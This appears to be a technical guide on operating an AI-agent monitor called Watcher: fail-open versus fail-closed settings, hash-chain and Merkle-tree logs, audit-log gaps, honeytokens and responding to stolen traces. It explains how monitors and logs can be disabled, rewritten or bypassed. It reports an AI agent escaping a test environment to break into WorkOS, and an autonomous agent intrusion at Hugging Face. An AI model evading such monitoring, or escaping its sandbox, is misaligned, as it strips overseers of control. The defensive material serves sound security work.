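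Requiring two people for every change can be dangerous in an emergency. If a bad rule is blocking every agent and only one administrator is on call, that person needs a way to fix it. A company can keep an emergency account for this, with its password in a sealed store and an alert to several people whenever somebody uses it.

### What happens when the monitor fails

A company has to decide whether its agents keep working when the monitor can't review their actions. If they continue, a harmful action may go through unreviewed. If they stop, a monitor failure halts everybody's work, and an attacker who can break the monitor can cause that deliberately.

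Watcher's answer depends on what has failed. For calls that need grading, with blocking turned on, Apollo Research describes these cases:

| Failure | What Watcher does |
|---|---|
| The server answers but grading fails | Asks the developer, unless an administrator has chosen to deny or allow such calls |
| The server is repeatedly unreachable | Pauses grading for a minute and leaves calls to the agent's own permission prompt |
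| The client on the machine is not running | Waits about 10 seconds, or up to two minutes during a start or update, then denies the call |
| Nobody is signed in on the machine | Steps aside and leaves the agent's own permission rules to decide |

Quitting the client stops an agent's riskier work, but signing out leaves the agent running with only its own permission checks. The client reports signed-out machines, and a company that relies on blocking should follow up on them.

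The setting that allows calls when grading fails can also turn off grading that still works. If Watcher's stronger grading model fails repeatedly, Watcher normally keeps using the cheaper one to approve harmless calls and asks about the rest. With the failure setting on "allow", it stops using both models until the stronger one recovers and lets through every call that would have needed a grade.

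The earlier break-even example, in which the monitor prevented $100,000 of losses a year, can give a rough idea of the costs. Suppose the monitor fails for 10 of the year's 2,000 working hours. If agents continue during that time, the company loses 0.5% of the benefit, or $500 on average. If they stop, and 200 developers whose time costs $100 an hour each lose half their output, the company loses 200 × 10 × 0.5 × $100, or $100,000. With these invented figures, letting the agents continue is far cheaper.

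That comparison assumes the monitor fails at random, but an attacker could disable it just before doing something it would have stopped. If such an attack has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 million, letting agents continue adds $100,000 to the expected annual loss, which makes the two choices cost about the same.

Most companies can make different choices for different actions. Watcher's fixed rules still work when the client or the server is down, as long as somebody is signed in. A company can use them to deny a few irreversible commands, such as deleting a production database, and let ordinary edits continue. Asking the developer is reasonable for the remaining actions, although someone who has to answer dozens of prompts an hour will probably stop reading them.

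Agents that run overnight need their own setting because nobody is there to answer when Watcher asks about a call. When Claude Code runs without an interactive prompt, Watcher immediately denies any call it would otherwise have asked about, so a short grading failure could ruin a long job.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Splitting up the monitor's powers makes it harder to alter records, but somebody always has enough database access to do it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect the change. It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a secure hash function makes it impractical to find two texts with the same hash.

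In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the log holds four records, and an attacker changes the third to hide the theft of a configuration file. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

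| i | Original record | Record after the attack | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer asks about a database error | Same | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads the configuration file | Same | b40a | b40a |
| 3 | Agent sends the file to an outside server | Agent runs the tests | 92fd | 5e38 |
| 4 | Agent reports that it has finished | Same | 1d67 | c09b |

An investigator recomputes the hashes from the beginning and finds the first mismatch at record 3. The fourth hash is also wrong because it depends on the third, although nobody changed the fourth record.

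The attacker could replace the third stored hash with 5e38, but the first mismatch would then appear at record 4. They would have to replace that hash too, and every later one in a longer log. An attacker who controls the whole log can do this, because the formula is public and needs no secret, and so produce a valid chain containing a false record. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which proposes cryptographic checks on agents' actions, measured under 15 microseconds for each update to a hash chain. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million records would take less than 15 seconds.

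People who build these logs acknowledge that an attacker could rewrite them. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a user's own computer. Zhang says PunkGo's guarantees don't cover attackers with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. Kodathala warns that nobody could detect a complete rewrite of aiAuthZ's audit records unless the latest hash had been saved elsewhere.

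### Publishing the latest hash

The monitor can make such tampering detectable by regularly sending its latest hash to an independent system. If it published 1d67 before the attack, the rebuilt chain's final hash, c09b, won't match. One short value is enough to reveal a change to any record up to that point, because the last hash depends on all of them. Publishing the number of records as well helps reveal deletions, since an attacker could remove records 3 and 4 and the remaining two would still form a valid chain.

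This works only if the attacker can't change the published hashes too. The independent system needs its own administrators and logins, and the monitor's credential for it should allow adding new hashes but not changing old ones. Somebody also has to compare the hashes regularly, preferably with a program that the monitor's administrators don't control.

The attacker can still rewrite anything recorded since the recorder last published a hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) calculate in *Agent Flight Recorder* that if an agent produces one record a second and the recorder publishes a hash every 100 records, an attacker can rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of records. Publishing every 1,000 records extends that to about 17 minutes.

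Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a log of 10,000 records at ten positions to test which changes each layer of protection would reveal. A hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final record because, in their design, each hash is stored in the record that follows. Sealing the records in batches revealed those changes too. Only published hashes revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log, each valid on its own, and shows them to different people.

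They published the hashes on a public blockchain so that two organisations in a dispute wouldn't have to agree on whom to trust. At the prices they assumed, this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a company auditing its own monitor internally can use a hash chain in write-once storage, which doesn't allow later changes, instead of a blockchain.

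Apollo Research's security page doesn't mention a hash chain for Watcher's traces, so a customer that wants one would probably have to build it from exported records. Watcher keeps only the current decision for each tool call, and a later upload can replace it, so the chain would have to add each replacement as a new record after the old one.

Operators can also delete old traces without breaking the chain. aiAuthZ encrypts sensitive content and deletes it by erasing the encrypted text, leaving the rest of the record in place. A log can do the same by chaining hashes of the content instead of the content itself. A thief could still test guesses against the hash of a short password, so the log should hash the encrypted text, or add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the content.

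### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To check one old record in a hash chain, an outsider needs all the records or hashes that connect it to a published value. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For the four records above, it works like this:

1. The log hashes each record separately, giving A, B, C and D.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that E = H(A || B) and F = H(C || D).
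3. It hashes those two together. The result, H(E || F), is the root, and the log publishes it.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the outsider the record and the hashes D and E. The outsider hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the record was in the log and nobody has changed it since. The outsider learns nothing about the other three records except two hashes.

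Proving that a record is in a tree of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For about a million records, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A company could use such a proof to show a customer or regulator one tool call without handing over every session in its monitor.

Merkle trees already protect the public logs of website certificates. *RFC 9162*, the standard for those logs, also uses them to show that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one. If someone has a signed receipt for an entry and the log's operator later can't prove that the entry is there, that failure is evidence that something is wrong with the log.

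### What tamper-evident logging costs

The published measurements suggest that overhead is no reason to avoid these methods. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), for example, tested a service that collects agents' records in batches of 256 and checks each batch as it arrives.

| System | Measured speed | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 48 microseconds per record (median) | 512 bytes per record, against 272 for a plain log |
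| Zhang | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action (median), about 400 actions a second | 448-byte proofs at 10,000 entries |
| *Agent-Native Telemetry* | 284,000 records a second on each processor core | 0.672 bytes of cryptographic data per record |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Under 15 microseconds per chain update, about 0.1 milliseconds per signature | Not given |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The 512 bytes include the record itself, while the 0.672 bytes cover only the added cryptographic data, which is shared among a batch. Zhang's time also includes checking the agent's permissions. Even the slowest of these times is short compared with a language model call, which *Authenticated Workflows* puts at 50 to 500 milliseconds.

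PunkGo's 400 actions a second is ample for one person's computer, but a large company could overload it if, for example, 500 agents shared one log and each made one call a second. Publishing hashes can also cause occasional delays. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, the slowest 1% of records took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was preparing and signing a publication, which a production system could do in the background. Most of the records in that test were synthetic, and only 38 came from real coding agents.

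### Records that were false or incomplete from the start

A hash chain doesn't keep records secret, so a thief who copies the log can read it unless the company has encrypted it. It also can't show that a record was true when it was written, or that no records were left out.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider's software falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

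Records can be incomplete even without an attacker. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a coding agent used in research, lost tool calls from its saved records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one model. The agent accepts one call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the agent's software refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal, so the saved record looked complete.

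Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and language models which records had been altered. By majority vote, people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones.

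A second record from an independent source worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran agents in a closed environment that kept its own log of everything passing between the agent's software and the model, and of every program the agent started. They checked this log and the agent's own record against each other. In their strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

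The comparison needed some tuning to reach that result. In an earlier test, using exceptions the researchers had chosen beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless pattern. With a longer list of exceptions, it flagged one. The tasks all took seven minutes or less, so a company should expect some false alarms when it first compares logs from long sessions.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a simple model of an audit to prove that a second source is necessary. If an agent's software omits a forbidden action from its log, the log is identical to the one the software would have written if the action had never happened, so nobody who reads only that log can tell the two cases apart. Signatures and published hashes don't help, because they cover the same incomplete records. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three emails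 and passes every check, but the company's mail server shows that four left the agent's account.

One reliable record can be enough to show that an agent broke a rule, but showing that it never broke one requires a source that would have captured every violation. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a vendor that offers a tamper-proof log as evidence that its agents behaved well, and should ask who else recorded the agents' actions.

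Watcher does not fully provide that second source when it collects traces from developers' machines, because its client uploads the transcript that the agent's software wrote. Anything missing from the transcript may also be missing from Watcher's copy. A gateway such as Aperture records the traffic between the agent and the model directly. A company that runs both tools could compare their records, provided that different people administer them and neither tool gets its data from the other. The gateway records only that traffic, so to find out what a command did, the company also needs a record from the machine or service where it ran.

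In a constructed case, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record, so the log of model traffic also recorded a pass. The separate log of programs still recorded the failure, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

A second full record also gives attackers another set of traces to steal. Dai and colleagues stored an independent log 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, and it had to be at least 1.08 times their size. Zhao suggests that the second source keep only the fields needed for the comparison. For emails, that could be the time, the recipient and a hash of the attachment. A thief would learn much less from such a log than from the traces, but the log can't replace a trace that an attacker has destroyed. To recover lost traces, a company needs a full copy, and the monitor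 should be able to add to that copy but not read or delete anything in it.

The model provider may hold another independent record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. An intruder who controlled both the monitor and the company's second log could not have altered those copies. A company with zero data retention can't make this check, because the provider keeps no copy.

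## Detecting a compromise and containing it

Stealing a copy of the traces doesn't change them, so a hash chain can't reveal the theft. To detect it, a company needs to log who reads the monitor's data and set up alerts for suspicious reads.

### What Watcher's audit log covers

Watcher keeps an admin audit log by default. According to Apollo Research's *Operations*, the log records each time a person or an API key reads somebody else's session, lists or searches sessions, deletes session content or changes the organisation's settings. Each entry identifies who made the request and which records it concerned, but contains no session content. For reads, it also gives the grounds for access, such as a standing permission or a temporary approval. An investigator could use the log to list every session that a stolen administrator login had opened.

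Other tools may not include one. Langfuse, another platform for tracing AI applications, lists audit logs as a feature of its enterprise edition.

Watcher's log also has gaps:

- The API writes the log, so someone who connects directly to the database or copies a backup leaves no line in it.
- Routine reads of one's own sessions don't count. A thief with a developer's login can read that developer's whole history unrecorded.
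- If Watcher can't write to the log, it answers the request anyway. It also never prunes the log, so a full disk could end the record while people go on reading.
- The file stays on Watcher's own server, where an intruder with control of the machine could edit it or turn it off.

Postgres can keep its own log of connections, and a company can set an alert for any that don't come from Watcher's programs or the backup job. For the last two gaps, the company can copy each log line to a separate system as it appears. Opening the session list always adds a line, so a script could also open it every hour and raise an alarm if the new line doesn't reach the separate system.

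### How WorkOS missed five days of access

WorkOS, the login service that Watcher can use, had a breach in October 2026 that its alerts did not catch. The intruder got into an internal tool for the sales team that, like an agent monitor, gathered records from several systems in one place, including customer accounts, support discussions and summaries of sales calls. WorkOS found no effect on its production services.

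According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an intruder first accessed the tool on 25 October. The tool was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a weak credential meant for developers' own test copies. On 30 October the intruder retrieved records in bulk, and the tool had no limit on how fast this could be done. An employee noticed an unusually high number of queries to the customer database, but only after the copying was over.

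An alert on query volume could have caught the bulk retrieval in progress, but probably not the quieter access of the previous five days. To catch that earlier access, WorkOS would have needed an alert for use of the test credential or for requests from outside its network. A company should set both kinds on its monitor.

Suppose the busiest reviewer at a company opens 40 sessions a day, and the company sets an alert at 200 a day for each account. The alert would rarely go off by mistake, and a thief who tried to copy 200,000 sessions at full speed would trigger it almost at once. A thief who stayed just under the limit would need about 1,000 days. With ten stolen logins it would take only about 100, so the company should also set an alert on the total number of sessions opened across all accounts. Having the server refuse reads beyond the limit slows the thief even if nobody sees the alert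 until morning.

Sudden growth in Watcher's log is another clue. Each line takes 300 to 600 bytes, so someone who opened 200,000 sessions one at a time would add 60 to 120 megabytes to a file that normally stays small. Apollo Research warns that the file can also grow suddenly when an administrator first sets a retention period, because Watcher logs each old session it clears. But an intruder with an administrator account could cause the same growth by setting the shortest period, seven days, to destroy evidence, so a change to the retention setting should trigger its own alert.

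### Limiting where keys work

A stolen key is much less useful if the service accepts it only from certain network addresses. After its breach, Cursor extended such restrictions to the service providers that allowed them. A monitor's database can accept connections only from the servers that need it, and its dashboard can require the company's own network. Each refusal is also a warning, because a valid key arriving from an unfamiliar address usually means that someone has stolen the key or misconfigured a server.

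These limits don't stop an attacker who can connect from a permitted address. Cursor's key leaked from Fireworks, and an intruder inside Fireworks' systems might have been able to use it from Fireworks' addresses. A supplier's key therefore also needs a daily limit on how much data it can fetch.

### Planting decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a key that looks real but grants no access and triggers an alarm when someone tries it. No legitimate program has reason to use it, so an alarm nearly always means that someone has read the location where it was stored. Decoys can reveal a theft that left no trace in any access log, such as the copying of a backup.

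To plant a decoy key in a monitor, a company can record a dummy session in which an agent reads a file containing the key. In a real session, the agent might try to use it. If the company redacts traces before storing them, it has to exempt the decoy, and if it deletes traces after 30 days, it has to plant a new decoy every month. If the database, the backups and the Slack channel each contain a different decoy, the company can tell which of them leaked. The list of decoys belongs outside the monitor.

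Suppose a monitor holds 80 working credentials and the company adds 20 decoys that look the same. A thief who tries them in random order has a 20% chance of hitting a decoy on the first try and about a 90% chance of hitting at least one within ten tries. A hit would be a useful warning, but the thief would probably have used several real credentials by then.

Decoys don't detect a thief who wants only the source code. Experienced attackers can also recognise some decoys from popular services without trying them. The alarm shows that somebody has a copy of the traces, but not when they took it or what else they took.

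### The response in order

The table lists seven steps for responding to a breach of a monitor, alongside the measures Cursor reported after its traces were stolen.

| Step | What Cursor reported |
|---|---|
| 1. Cut off the intruder | Deactivated the key it had issued to Fireworks, and temporarily shut down more of its own services than the evidence required |
| 2. Save evidence outside the affected system | Hired outside forensics experts, with no details of what it saved |
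| 3. Establish which traces the thief read | Identified the users whose traces were in the bucket |
| 4. Search those traces for credentials | Found credentials belonging to a small number of customers |
| 5. Revoke credentials, most powerful first | Replaced the exposed ones, highest risk first, then all those in use across its internal systems |
| 6. Check the systems they open | Cut off further access as it found it, checked every extension in its marketplace and redeployed its production systems |
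| 7. Notify customers | Sent team administrators lists of the exact keys to replace, and asked the issuers to revoke them |

Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt. Its measures cover most of the list, but it gives no dates for the early steps, so outsiders can't tell how much time the attacker had.

### Cutting access and saving evidence

The safest first move is to disconnect the monitor's server from the network. The company can then cancel every login session, API key and database password the monitor uses. Resetting one stolen password is not enough, because an intruder with an administrator account may have created other accounts or keys. If the intruder got in through a supplier, the company has to cut off that supplier. David recommends practising this in advance, and notes that Uber cut its data connections on the day its supplier warned it.

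Disconnecting a server is better than restarting or wiping it. Watcher's clean-up program runs at startup, so if the company has set a retention period, a restart could delete sessions that investigators need. Watcher also deletes most of the clients' 15-minute status reports after eight days. These reports show which machines had their hooks in place and whether anyone had paused grading, so they could reveal whether the intruder interfered with monitoring.

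The company should therefore copy the database, the audit log, the status reports and the firewall's records to storage run by different administrators. Watcher's support bundle, an archive of diagnostic files for troubleshooting, can't replace these copies because it leaves out the audit log and the session content. The database copy holds every stolen password, so only a few people should be able to open it.

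Good logs can also correct a wrong first guess about the attacker. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework, and it linked to accounts of real campaigns that used such tools. Soon afterwards, a security researcher explained that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken in by accident. WorkOS and a forensics firm could check this by comparing the researcher's timestamps and request details with WorkOS's own logs, but they had only the researcher's word that the copied data was gone.

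### Working out which traces the thief read

If the intruder used a stolen login, Watcher's audit log should list the sessions they opened. If they reached the database, a backup or the server itself, the company should assume they took everything stored there. The same applies if the surviving logs begin after the intruder's first access.

Identifying the owners of stolen transcripts can be hard too. Notion contacted the affected workspaces although most of its stolen transcripts were unlabelled. It hasn't explained how it identified them, but it may have compared the text with its own records. A company that removes developers' names from its traces should keep a separate list that links each session to its owner, or it may not know whom to warn.

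AI can speed up this work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. A company that uses a model to search stolen traces should run it on its own hardware if it can, since an outside provider would also receive any passwords in the traces.

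### Which credentials to replace

Suppose a thief copies 200,000 traces and 0.1% of them each contain a different credential, for a total of 200 credentials. If 60% have expired, 80 still work. A scanner that finds 90% of credentials would find about 72 of those 80 and miss about 8. These figures and the costs below are invented.

Missing eight of the 80 credentials leaves the company in almost as much danger as before. If each of the eight gives the thief a 20% chance of reaching something useful, as in the earlier example of ten stolen credentials, the chance that at least one does is about 83%, compared with close to 100% for all 80. A second scanner helps if it misses different credentials, but scanners tend to miss the same unusual formats.

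The alternative is to replace every credential the agents could have seen, whether or not a scanner found it. Say the company has 400 in use, and each takes $200 of staff time to replace. Replacing only the 72 costs $14,400, and replacing all 400 costs $80,000. The extra $65,600 is worth spending if a break-in through a missed credential would cost more than about $79,000 ($65,600 divided by 0.83), as it probably would for most companies.

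Replacing everything is also better when the company doesn't know which traces the thief read, or has never tested its scanner on its own types of password. Braintrust took this approach in May. A day after learning of its breach from a report of suspicious behaviour, it advised all its customers to replace the model keys they had stored with it, according to SecurityWeek. It also told them to check the new keys' timestamps to confirm the change.

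A company with tens of thousands of credentials may not be able to replace them all without breaking its own services. It could instead replace all the powerful ones and rely on the scanner to find which of the rest were exposed. Either way, it needs a list of credentials from the systems that issue them, because it can't use the traces to identify the ones the scanner missed.

Responders should first revoke credentials that can create other credentials or publish software, since a thief can use them to get back in or to reach other people. They should then revoke credentials for production databases and customer records, followed by those for source code, and then model keys with a spending limit. Revoking everything the scanner found is quicker than testing which keys have expired.

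Replacing a key doesn't help until the old one stops working, as Aqua found when it replaced Trivy's credentials without revoking all the old ones at once. The company should also keep the new keys out of the monitor. A developer who asks a coding agent to replace a password may put the new one into a trace, where an intruder who still has access can read it.

### Checking other systems and telling customers

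For each credential that worked, the company has to check the logs of the system it opens, starting from the intruder's earliest possible access rather than the day the company noticed the compromise. At WorkOS that would have meant going back five more days. Signs of an intruder include logins from unfamiliar addresses, new accounts and new keys. If the intruder did get in, the company has to search everything the intruder could read there for more credentials, and check those the same way. Cursor's attacker found credentials in support emails, and searching only the stolen traces would have missed them.

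Customers can't replace a key they don't know is at risk, so a company shouldn't wait for a complete account before warning them. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November, the day after Fireworks confirmed the final dataset. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion had also disclosed exposed third-party API keys by 17 November. A company that warns customers early should therefore tell them that it may find more exposed data. Under European data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator.

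The most useful notices tell people exactly what to do. Cursor's first notice included signs of infection and clean-up steps, and the company later sent administrators their lists of keys. Notion lets affected customers read their stolen transcripts inside their own workspace, which avoids emailing another copy to everybody. A company that hosts its own monitor has to warn its developers in the same way, since many of the passwords will be theirs.

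### Supervising agents while the monitor is offline

Disconnecting the monitor leaves the agents running with less supervision. Watcher's clients can still apply their fixed rules, but the intruder may have changed them. Watcher keeps every saved version of its client settings, so an administrator can look for unauthorised changes. The company should compare the settings on several machines with a trusted copy and send corrections through its ordinary software-management system, not through Watcher.

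People can't simply take over the reviewing. Suppose a company has 40 agents that run unattended, each making 1,000 tool calls a day, and 5% of the calls need a decision. That is 2,000 decisions a day, or about 33 hours of work at one minute each. The company should stop the agents that can change production systems and cancel their credentials so they can't restart by accident. The other agents can continue in an isolated environment with no lasting credentials, as long as a person checks their output before anyone uses it.

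Developers who supervise their agents directly can keep working without the monitor if the agents' own permission prompts are on and automatic approval is off. They will probably see more prompts than usual. Apollo Research advertises that Watcher interrupts "only" when it matters, so routine actions may need approval again without it. Any fixed rules against irreversible commands should stay on.

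The company can review this period later from the transcripts on developers' machines. Claude Code normally keeps these for 30 days, so a company that expects a long outage should extend that limit. It should also block the clients from contacting the old server, or they may upload new sessions to a machine the intruder controls.

When the company rebuilds the monitor, it should use a new server, new credentials and a backup from before the intruder's first access. Apollo Research tells operators to restore a backup into an empty database, because objects created after the backup can otherwise survive. After a break-in, those objects could include something the intruder left behind. Once the clients reconnect, their status reports show which machines have working hooks and how many records are still waiting to be uploaded, so the company can lift the temporary restrictions one machine at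 a time.
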